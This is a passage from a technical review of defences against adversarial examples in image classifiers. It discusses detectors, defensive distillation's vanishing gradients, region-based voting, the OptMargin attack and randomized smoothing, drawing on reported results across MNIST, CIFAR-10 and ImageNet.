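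The reason was the blank border around MNIST digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns lie mostly on these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. An attack that changes every pixel makes the border slightly positive, and the detector responds to that. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images on that dataset.

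This failure comes from the defence rather than the evaluation, because principal component analysis has no learning rate or random starting weights for an evaluator to get wrong, and the detector did work on the original dataset. The explanation also implies that an attacker can evade the detector on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial digits that changed only the leading patterns, and the detector missed them.

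The case against kernel density is nearly as strong. Feinman and colleagues proposed comparing an image's activations in the last hidden layer, $h(x)$, with those of the training images $X_t$ that have the predicted label $t$:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{u\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(u)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A low value means that the image has few close neighbours in its supposed class, so the detector flags it. This worked on MNIST against the oblivious attacker. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, so they looked more typical of the wrong class than the originals did of the right one.

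Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that usually moves in the wrong direction. The width $\sigma$ and the base classifier could matter, and Carlini and Wagner report results for one classifier, with 91.5% accuracy. The width would have to be unusually badly chosen to cause such a reversal, so the result is mostly evidence against the method on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector works on MNIST because it is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is already fairly robust at recognising digits. Even on MNIST, their adaptive attack evaded the detector with a mean change of 3.81, up from 2.05, and people begin to notice the alterations at that size.

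The statistical comparison, also from Grosse and colleagues, has an easier task because it receives a whole set of images, either all natural or all adversarial, and tests whether they come from the same distribution as a known natural set. It failed on MNIST with 100 images and on CIFAR-10 even with the full test set of 10,000. Retraining cannot explain these failures because the method has no network to train, but it does approximate the ideal test, and a different approximation might do better.

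Feinman and colleagues' other detector, by contrast, did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It runs the classifier about 30 times with dropout, which switches off a different random set of units each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Against Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attack, it caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate for CIFAR-10, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of threshold. Still, an evaluator who ran only this attack would have reported that the defence transfers very well.

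Their first adaptive attack used a combined function like $G$, and the detector still caught 60% of the results. Gradient descent works poorly on this function because the variation score changes by orders of magnitude. For their second adaptive attack, they fixed several random choices of switched-off units and looked for one image that would fool all the resulting networks. This succeeded 98% of the time, so the high detection rates under the first two attacks were due to weak attacks. The detector did force larger changes to the images, with a mean of 3.68 on MNIST and about five times the usual change on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten that they did not completely break.

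### A detector from its inventors and a retrained one

A year later, Athalye and colleagues used a simple precaution against the retraining problem. They were testing a detector that Ma and colleagues had based on local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, a measure of how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a point. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a batch of ordinary images, the estimate is

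$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}.$$

For points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional region, the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality is close to $d$. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. Their detector computes the estimate at every layer of the classifier and passes the results to a logistic regression, which needs adversarial examples for training. The detector therefore depends on the base classifier, the attack used to make the training examples, and the number of neighbours $k$ used in the estimate.

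Athalye and colleagues obtained one detector from its inventors, who had trained it on Carlini and Wagner's attack, and trained another themselves on the fast gradient sign method. They then ran an oblivious attack on the base classifier, adjusted to produce high-confidence adversarial examples, which the classifier assigns to the wrong class by a wide margin. With an ℓ∞ limit of only 0.015, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of the adversarial examples as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

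If the inventors' own detector fails, the evaluator's training can't be the cause. The second detector shows that the failure is not limited to one training attack. However, Athalye and colleagues report a single figure of 97% rather than one for each detector. Ma and colleagues had said that they meant LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, but the experiment does refute their suggestion that the measure would be hard to evade. Their own adaptive attack had never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent getting stuck, because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image does.

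Later results for LID show how much the training attack can matter on a new dataset. Yun and colleagues report its AUC against oblivious PGD with and without PGD examples in the training set. On ImageNet, the AUC is 0.981 with them and 0.526, close to guessing, without them. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.680 with them and 0.613 without them. An evaluator who moved LID to ImageNet could therefore report near-perfect detection or near-total failure, depending on a training choice that is easy to overlook. The same choice determines whether LID does better on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10.

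Their comparison changes the base classifier as well as the dataset, from a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 to a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Another detector in the comparison, the deep nearest-neighbour method DkNN, rises from 0.512 on CIFAR-10 to 0.780 on ImageNet against PGD. It may be better suited to ImageNet's richer images or to DenseNet's activations. Detectors carried over badly between classifiers in *GraphRectify*, so the second explanation deserves as much weight as the first.

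### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers test detectors on more datasets than their predecessors did, and usually retrain the older detectors for comparison. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden University, is the most explicit about how it did so. It covers MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of about 99,000 small colour photographs of house numbers. Rojas's own detector uses ten small networks trained to imitate the activations of a larger one on ordinary images, and flags an image when they fail to match those activations.

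For comparison, Rojas retrained three earlier detectors from public code with their published settings: LID, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, and ACGAN, which uses an image-generating network. The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee and colleagues, measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for its class, allowing for how the activations vary together. Rojas could not include methods without usable PyTorch code. Rojas trained five versions of each detector with different seeds, except on ImageNet, where training took too much computation to repeat. The ImageNet results also omit ACGAN.

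Against an oblivious PGD attack, the Mahalanobis detector was clearly the strongest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Rojas's detector did slightly better than it on MNIST and SVHN. The results differed more under an adaptive attack. On SVHN, the attack succeeded against Rojas's detector only about 20% of the time, but almost always against the other three. It had high success rates against all four detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and did not defeat any of them on MNIST.

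The SVHN result is the thesis's best evidence for the new detector, but it is also where the tuning was least equal. Rojas had no published SVHN settings for ACGAN, so he reused the CIFAR-10 ones, whereas he chose the new detector's learning rate and image-patch size for SVHN after some short tests. Rojas argues that retuning the older methods might bring only marginal gains, since their inventors had already searched for good settings. That is reasonable for the datasets they searched on, but much less so for settings borrowed from another dataset, given how much N-FGSM's score on PathMNIST changed with its step size. Borrowed settings cannot explain the whole gap, because LID and the Mahalanobis detector failed in the same way.

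Rojas's adaptive attack may also have been weak. It took 20 steps with no restarts, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Rojas kept the attack short because testing all twelve ways of balancing it between classifier and detector already took about 100 seconds per image. A longer attack might do considerably better on SVHN and MNIST.

An independent experiment supports the poor result for Mahalanobis distance. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, which has larger photographs but fewer labelled ones. They fitted four simple detectors themselves and attacked each through its own score. One was a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores how activations vary together. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, the attack evaded this detector 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, 97.0% on SVHN and 99.7% on STL-10.

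This result alone is weak evidence about the full Mahalanobis detector, because the simplification might have caused the fragility. But Rojas used Lee and colleagues' code and got much the same outcome on SVHN and CIFAR-10, although Rojas let the attacker make changes about three times as large. The two experiments used different code and different versions of the detector, so they are unlikely to share a training mistake. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than repeating either experiment with more seeds would have been.

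Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second copy of the classifier, trained to recover the correct label from adversarial examples aimed at both networks. It flags an image when it gives the classifier's answer a low probability. The adaptive attack evaded it 57.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, 56.9% on SVHN and 51.3% on STL-10, averaged over three seeds. When they retrained it on CIFAR-10 without the adversarial examples, evasion rose to 99.8%, as high as for the simple detectors. The detector's advantage therefore depended on training with adversarial examples, which its rivals lacked, so it is unlikely to have won only because the rivals were fitted carelessly.

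An ℓ2 attack with a limit of 3.0 evaded the same detector about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but only 37.6% of the time on STL-10. Image size may explain part of the difference. STL-10 images are 96 pixels square and the others are 32, so at full size the same limit is spread over nine times as many pixel values. Keeping the limit at 3.0 may therefore have made the detector look much better on STL-10.

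The number of classes also matters when a detector fits a statistic to each class. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) introduces a detector that matches or beats LID and the Mahalanobis detector under simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but falls behind the Mahalanobis detector under stronger attacks on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes this to the detector's estimates of how activations vary together, which become unstable with many classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. If that explanation is right, the weakness comes from using the method with this little data, and an evaluator could check by cutting CIFAR-10 to 500 training images per class.

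Detector results on ImageNet are incomplete. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) includes an older detector, ContraNet, that does not scale to ImageNet, and describes another, A²D, as one of the few tested on the full dataset. Yun and colleagues had too little memory to run the older detectors against AutoAttack on ImageNet. A ranking on ImageNet therefore covers only the detectors that someone had the computing resources to run, and often only the less demanding attacks.

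A detector's released weights may not show how well it can perform on a new dataset. *RAID* (2025) tests this for a different task, recognising AI-generated pictures. The experimenters first ran existing detectors with their released weights on D³, a newer collection of images. They then retrained four of the detectors on D³, and scores improved on every measure for all but one detector. Had they kept the original weights, they would have attacked detectors that were already performing below their potential, even though the inventors had trained them.

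## Defensive distillation: when a retrained copy is good enough

The retraining was often a possible explanation for Carlini and Wagner's results on detectors. They also trained their own networks to test defensive distillation, but bad training is a much less plausible explanation for those results, because the defence's apparent success comes from arithmetic that every faithful copy repeats.

### The procedure, and what a new dataset requires

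A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns its raw class scores (known as logits) into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues add a temperature $T$ to this layer. For an input $x$ with logits $z_1,\dots,z_N$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{z_l(x)/T}}.$$

Setting $T=1$ gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

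1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the dataset at temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at $T$, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the soft labels at $T$.
4. Deploy the student at temperature 1.

A soft label can record, for instance, that a badly written 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped this extra information would stop the student from fitting the training images too closely, so that its output would change more smoothly around each image.

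An evaluator with a new dataset has to train the teacher and the student and choose the temperature $T$, and each of these steps can affect clean accuracy. The student learns to match the teacher, so it tends to inherit the teacher's mistakes. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, show that the temperature also divides the training gradients by $T$, so a learning rate that suits ordinary training may be far too small at $T=100$.

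Papernot and colleagues say that defenders must find the temperature $T$ by experiment. At $T=20$, their clean accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10, and no temperature they tried lowered it by more than 1.4 points. Clean accuracy is therefore little help in choosing $T$. Defenders could instead pick the temperature at which an attack fails most often, but this may simply select the setting that best disables that attack.

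### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, JSMA, which uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes them by a large amount. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. At $T=100$, distillation cut the attack success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

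Distilling at $T=1$ gave almost no protection, with attack success rates of 91% and 92.78%. Soft labels alone were therefore not enough, and protection appeared only as the temperature rose. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) trained new MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% on the undefended network to under 1.5% at $T=100$.

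### Why the gradients vanish

Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than its nearest rival. The softmax divides the logits by the temperature $T$, so a network at temperature $T$ needs a gap of $5T$ to be equally confident. Training rewards confidence, so the logits grow to compensate. The weights still produce this larger gap when the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

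| Network | Logit gap | Gap after dividing by temperature | Probability of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $T=1$ | 5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Student in training, $T=100$ | 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Student deployed, $T=1$ | 500 | 500 | about $10^{-217}$ |

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the last probability as zero. The gradient then disappears too. At temperature 1, the effect of pixel $x_j$ on the probability of class $i$ is

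$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}=F_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}-\sum_l F_l\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

If the top class has probability 1 and the rest have 0, the bracket is zero for the top class and the factor $F_i$ is zero for every other class. The gradients are then all zero, so an attack that relies on them has no information about which pixels to change.

Measurements agree with this account. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. Papernot and colleagues had reported that 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had mean gradients below $10^{-40}$ at $T=100$, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as a sign of a smoother classifier. Their analysis showed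 that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients if the logits stay fixed, but the logits change during training. They acknowledged that the return to temperature 1 needed "further formal analysis".

Dividing every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the deployed student and a version with rescaled logits give every image the same label and have the same adversarial examples. The rescaled version has usable gradients, so an attacker can search for adversarial examples on it and use them against the student.

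### Attacks on independently distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner first tried this in a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They wrote their own version of the defence for MNIST, which had 99.1% clean accuracy, against 99.4% for the undefended network. They then modified JSMA to divide the logits by $T$ and to choose pixels by a slightly different rule. At $T=100$, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time on the undefended network, but they warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

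Their longer paper also covers CIFAR-10. They used the original architectures, trained at $T=100$ and discussed their implementation with Papernot, but exact copying was still difficult. Their table gives a momentum (a training setting) of 0.9 for MNIST where the original table has 0.5, and the original paper gives two different values for how fast the CIFAR-10 learning rate should fall. With many defences, differences like these would be a reason to doubt a bad result.

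The new attack avoids the softmax. To push an image $x'$ into class $t$, it minimises the size of the change plus a multiple of

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how confidently the network must choose the wrong class. The loss uses differences between logits, so large logits do not make its gradient vanish. Versions of the attack for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ all succeeded on 100% of images from both datasets.

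Cao later distilled networks at $T=100$ for comparison with region-based classification. Clean accuracy was 99.2% on MNIST and 88.3% on CIFAR-10, against 99.4% and 90.1% for the undefended networks. The CIFAR-10 loss of 1.8 points is larger than any that Papernot and colleagues reported, so this copy may not have been ideally tuned. On 100 test images per dataset, each aimed at all nine wrong classes, Carlini and Wagner's three attacks again succeeded every time. The mean ℓ2 changes they needed were:

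| Networks trained by | Dataset | Undefended | Distilled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | +25% |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | +82% |
| Cao | MNIST | 2.01 | 1.96 | −2% |
| Cao | CIFAR-10 | 0.192 | 0.251 | +31% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, fooling their distilled networks required noticeably larger changes to the images. Distillation may give a small benefit there, though far less than the original success rates implied.

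### Why these copies can support a verdict

The success rate of ordinary JSMA on Carlini and Wagner's retrained MNIST networks fell rapidly as the temperature rose, just as in the original paper. When they used their ℓ2 attack on networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the temperature had no visible effect on the size of change needed (the correlation was −0.05). The evidence for the defence was that certain attacks failed on it. The copies show the same failures, and the arithmetic explains them without assuming any robustness. It is therefore hard to maintain that the original networks had real robustness that the copies lost in retraining.

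The arithmetic shows that a failed gradient attack is weak evidence about a distilled network's robustness, but soft labels might still have moved the boundaries between classes to safer places. The successful attacks on actual networks are evidence against that. Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients, by feeding it high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended MNIST network. With $\kappa=40$, all of them worked. Between two undefended networks, $\kappa=20$ was enough, which is another sign that distillation has a small benefit.

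Copies can agree on a false result, so their agreement also needs an explanation. Papernot and McDaniel's follow-up networks reproduced the apparent robustness just as reliably as later ones reproduced the failure. The copies are also not all fully independent, since Cao used Carlini and Wagner's code both to train the MNIST network and to run their attacks. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence because it comes from a different architecture and different training code. *TEAM* (2020), which introduces another attack, re-implements distillation on both datasets at several temperatures and also finds only marginal protection.

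### Distilled models that did worse

Some distilled networks were easier to attack than undefended ones. On MNIST, Cao's targeted version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded 52% of the time against the distilled network and 38% against the undefended one. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded less often against the distilled network (64%) than against the undefended one (72%).

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained distilled networks at $T=50$ on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letter images. They found these networks "no better and often worse" than undefended ones. On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients used by the untargeted fast gradient sign method were zero, so the attack left the images unchanged. The distilled networks still misclassified adversarial examples made on other networks.

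These results do not establish that distillation makes networks weaker. Ross and Doshi-Velez were proposing a rival defence, and they tried a range of settings for it but only one temperature for distillation. Cao was also promoting another method. Poor tuning could easily explain a modest disadvantage, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect distillation to weaken a network.

The arithmetic also doesn't predict the result of every attack. On SVHN, the gradients in Ross and Doshi-Velez's networks did not vanish, probably because those networks were less confident. Underflow at $T=50$ requires a logit gap of about 2 after division by the temperature. Targeted attacks can also avoid vanishing gradients. If the software computes the usual loss directly from the logits, its gradient for a target class $t$ is close to $\partial z_{\text{top}}/\partial x-\partial z_t/\partial x$, which need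 not be zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that gradients returned when they switched to a targeted attack. But the targeted fast gradient sign method failed on Carlini and Wagner's networks even after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

Results also conflict for the version of JSMA that uses logits. Carlini and Wagner report that it fails on distilled networks, whereas Cao measured success rates of 98% and 100%. If an evaluator had relied on either of these attacks, the verdict would have depended on whose copy they used.

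### Later variants

The argument applies to any method that trains a network at a high temperature and deploys it at temperature 1. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) adds a network between teacher and student, but this does not prevent vanishing gradients if the final student still changes temperature in this way.

Xuan and colleagues dropped the teacher. They trained ordinary classifiers at high temperatures and attacked them at temperature 1, with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. At $T=100$ their CIFAR-10 network kept 94.29% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, about 20 points more than the best model on RobustBench. Attacking at temperature 1 makes the gradients vanish. With a typical gap of 5, underflow should begin at a training temperature of roughly 20, and their measured accuracy jumps from 0.56% at $T=10$ to 91.09% at $T=30$. Xuan and colleagues instead interpret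 the accuracy as robustness and say that the attack's gradients "are not attenuated" because the attack uses temperature 1.

Under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, the same network's accuracy was 37.32%. Even this is probably too high, because the attack left the ordinary $T=1$ network with 19.19% accuracy, whereas the simpler gradient attack had reduced it to zero. The pattern recurred on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, so the apparent robustness also transfers to new datasets. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) check for this problem automatically, with software that flags any image on which the gradient is exactly zero and treats it as a fault in the attack to fix before anyone reports a robustness figure.

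The argument does not apply to a variant from the defence's inventors. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accept that attackers can evade the original method and that it hides gradients. The variant keeps both networks at temperature 1. It runs the teacher 20 times with dropout to measure the teacher's uncertainty about each training image, and the student learns to assign uncertain images to an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, the only dataset they tried, clean accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% for an undefended network. Attacks through substitute networks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that hidden gradients were no longer the main obstacle.

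This version doesn't change the temperature, so nothing in its design should make the logits grow a hundredfold, and the old attack results don't show whether it is robust. It also has more settings to tune, including the weight on uncertainty, the number of dropout runs and two constants that Papernot and McDaniel chose by a grid search on MNIST. If an evaluator retrained it on CIFAR-10 and broke it, a poor choice of any of those settings could be the cause.

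## Region-based classification and later noise-averaging defences

Region-based classification gives an evaluator far fewer chances to make a mistake than retraining a distilled network, which may change every weight. Only the size of the region has to suit the dataset. Cao based the method on a measurement with a handwritten 0 from MNIST. Cao made nine adversarial versions of the image, one for each wrong label, and sampled 10,000 random points around each. For most of the nine, the classifier labelled the majority of the surrounding points 0, because the adversarial images were only just inside the wrong class.

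### The vote and the search for r

Suppose an input $x$ has $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The region around it is the hypercube

$$B(x,r)=\{\,y\in[0,1]^n : |y_j-x_j|\le r \text{ for every } j\,\}.$$

The method has three steps:

1. Sample $m$ points uniformly at random from $B(x,r)$. Cao used 1,000.
2. Run the base classifier on each point.
3. Return the label that occurs most often.

The vote can be worked out by hand if an image is a single number. Suppose the base classifier labels values from 0.50 to 0.56 as 6 and all other values as 0. An attacker moves an image labelled 0 from 0.45 to 0.52, where the base classifier labels it 6. The vote here uses ten evenly spaced points around 0.52 in place of random ones, and the base classifier labels them as follows.

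| r | Interval | Votes for 0 | Votes for 6 | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The vote recovers the right label once the region extends well beyond the pocket. If the base classifier labelled everything above 0.50 as 6, no value of $r$ would give 0 a majority. The defence therefore works only where the wrong class forms a thin pocket around the adversarial example, and an attacker can look for places where the wrong class is thicker.

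To choose $r$, Cao set aside 5,000 ordinary training images, started at $r=0$ and increased $r$ by 0.01 at a time until the vote's accuracy on those images fell below the base classifier's, then kept the last value before the fall. A larger region forces the attacker to push the image further into the wrong class, but a region that is too large includes other classes and makes the vote less accurate on ordinary images. The search gave 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images was 99.4% and 90.1%, the same as without the defence.

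This search is easy to repeat on a new dataset, but it can stop early by chance, because one extra error among the 5,000 images is enough to end it. A step of 0.01 is fine enough for MNIST, where the search took thirty steps, but coarse for CIFAR-10, where it took only two and the best $r$ could have been almost 0.03. Cao also changed the base architecture between datasets, from Carlini and Wagner's small network on MNIST to a more modern residual network on CIFAR-10. The gap between 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects the networks as well as the images.

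### What the vote stopped

The vote has no usable gradient, so Cao made adversarial examples on the base classifier and submitted them to the vote. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on the same test images that Cao used for distillation.

| Attack | MNIST, base | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 38% | 11% | 72% | 50% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 29% |
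| JSMA | 100% | 53% | 100% | 78% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 100% | 19.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |

The simple single-step attack worked better here than Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Their attacks minimise the change to the image, which leaves it close to the decision boundary, where the vote can most easily correct it. Simpler attacks push the image further past the boundary, so the vote is less likely to correct it.

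Overshooting may also explain why the iterative gradient sign attack succeeded 0.1% of the time on MNIST and 29% on CIFAR-10. Cao used a step of about 0.004 (1/256) on both datasets. The attack needed a mean change of 0.183 on the MNIST base classifier, so an extra step would add only about 2%. On CIFAR-10 it needed only 0.008, so an extra step could increase the change by half. If overshooting is the explanation, the 29% reflects the use of the same step size on both datasets more than the quality of the defence.

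An attacker can also overshoot on purpose by raising the confidence setting κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack. With κ at about 20, Cao's high-confidence examples beat the vote every time on MNIST, with changes 70% larger on average than the basic attack's. On CIFAR-10 they needed changes twice as large as the basic attack's. When Cao kept the smallest successful change for each image across a range of confidence settings, the mean ℓ2 change was 2.65 on MNIST (compared with 2.01 without the defence) and 0.26 on CIFAR-10 (compared with 0.18). The vote therefore makes the attacker's changes 30% to 45% larger, but doesn't stop an attacker who can accept that increase.

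Cao also designed an adaptive attack, which takes a change $\delta$ that fools the base classifier and stretches it:

$$x''=x+(1+\alpha)\,\delta .$$

Its best success rate was 64% on MNIST, with the change doubled ($\alpha=1$), and 85% on CIFAR-10, with $\alpha=1.8$. At larger $\alpha$ the success rate falls, because the image passes through the target class's region and leaves it. Cao cites the 64% as evidence of robustness. But the high-confidence attack in the same paper reached 100% on MNIST with a smaller average increase in the size of the change, so the adaptive attack was weaker.

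### The rivals that Cao trained

Cao compared region-based classification with two retrained defences, defensive distillation and adversarial training. For adversarial training, Cao used an early procedure from Goodfellow and colleagues that adds one adversarial example to the training set for each ordinary image. Cao generated these examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary.

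A much stronger adversarial training procedure, from Madry and colleagues, was already available, and it later kept 47% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. Cao called it the state of the art but did not use it, because it "significantly sacrifices classification accuracy for benign examples". Madry and colleagues had reported a large drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy, from 95.2% to 87.3%, but Cao's own adversarially trained network scored 88.1%, less than a point higher.

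Cao's adversarially trained network was also a poor substitute. On MNIST, the ℓ2 attack needed a mean change of 1.41 to fool it and 2.01 to fool the undefended network. An evaluator should be suspicious when a retrained defence does worse than no defence. The cause may be the use of DeepFool, since training on the smallest possible changes gives little protection against larger ones. Cao's results support the conclusion that region-based classification beat the networks in that experiment, but they provide very little evidence about adversarial training as Madry and colleagues practised it.

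### An attack that allows for the region

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on region-based classification called OptMargin. It treats the vote as a small committee. The attacker picks 20 fixed shifts $v_1,\dots,v_{20}$, of which 19 are random, mutually perpendicular and equal in size, and the last is zero. The attack then minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ell(x'+v_i),$$

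where $\ell$ is positive whenever the base classifier still prefers the correct class. An image that fools the classifier at all 20 points probably fools it at most points in between. Carlini and Wagner had beaten the dropout detector in much the same way, by fixing a few of its random choices.

The two base models for MNIST were small convolutional networks and the two for CIFAR-10 were wide residual networks, with architectures from Madry and colleagues' public robustness challenge. One model in each pair had ordinary training and the other had Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. The table gives the vote's accuracy on 100 images, with the base model's own accuracy in brackets.

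| Images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% (99%) | 100% (100%) | 93% (96%) | 86% (86%) |
| Fast gradient sign | 16% (9%) | 54% (94%) | 16% (17%) | 55% (55%) |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 95% (0%) | 89% (0%) | 71% (0%) | 79% (0%) |
| OptMargin | 1% (0%) | 10% (0%) | 5% (0%) | 5% (6%) |

On the ordinary MNIST model, OptMargin changed images by a little over twice as much on average as the basic ℓ2 attack. The change was visible, but the original digit remained clear. On CIFAR-10, OptMargin's average change was 37% larger than the basic attack's.

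He and colleagues did not repeat the search for $r$. They used Cao's values of 0.3 and 0.02, although their networks were different and half of them were adversarially trained. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the copied value was probably too large by Cao's rule, since it lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 93%, a difference of only three images. A smaller region should be easier to evade, so this error favoured the defence. For the adversarially trained models, the vote did not lower clean accuracy, so a full search might have found a larger $r$ and made evasion harder.

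Retuning would probably not make the defence effective, because an attacker who knows $r$ can enlarge the shifts to match. OptMargin's shifts on MNIST were already larger than they needed to be, with a root-mean-square size of 0.3 per pixel, compared with about 0.17 for a random point in a hypercube with $r=0.3$.

Adding the vote to the adversarially trained MNIST model reduced its accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack from 94% to 54%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 100%. Cao's search uses only clean images, so it could not have revealed this drop. Cao and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest boundary in many random directions, and found that adversarial training had brought the boundaries closer on MNIST and moved them further away on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who adds a vote to a new base model should therefore attack the combination, even if its clean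 accuracy looks perfect.

They also tested the vote on 450 ImageNet images, using a publicly available Inception-ResNet classifier, so they did not have to train a model. They kept $r$ at 0.02, the CIFAR-10 value. The vote raised accuracy on basic ℓ2 adversarial examples from 0% to 64%, but its accuracy on OptMargin examples was only 16%. Clean accuracy was 66% with the vote and 65% without, so Cao's search would have continued past 0.02. A region fitted to ImageNet might therefore raise that 16% slightly.

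### From a vote to a certificate

Up to this point, the only evidence for the vote was that certain attacks failed against it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, list Cao's method among earlier heuristics without guarantees, and prove one for a close relative. Randomised smoothing replaces the hypercube with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel and returns the label that the base classifier $f$ is most likely to give:

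$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the top label with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the top label, $p_B$ is at most 10% and $R=0.5\times1.28=0.64$. At 99% the radius is 1.16, and at 60% it is only 0.13.

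The proof finds the base classifier that would lose its majority soonest. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. The change then lowers the probability of the top label from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

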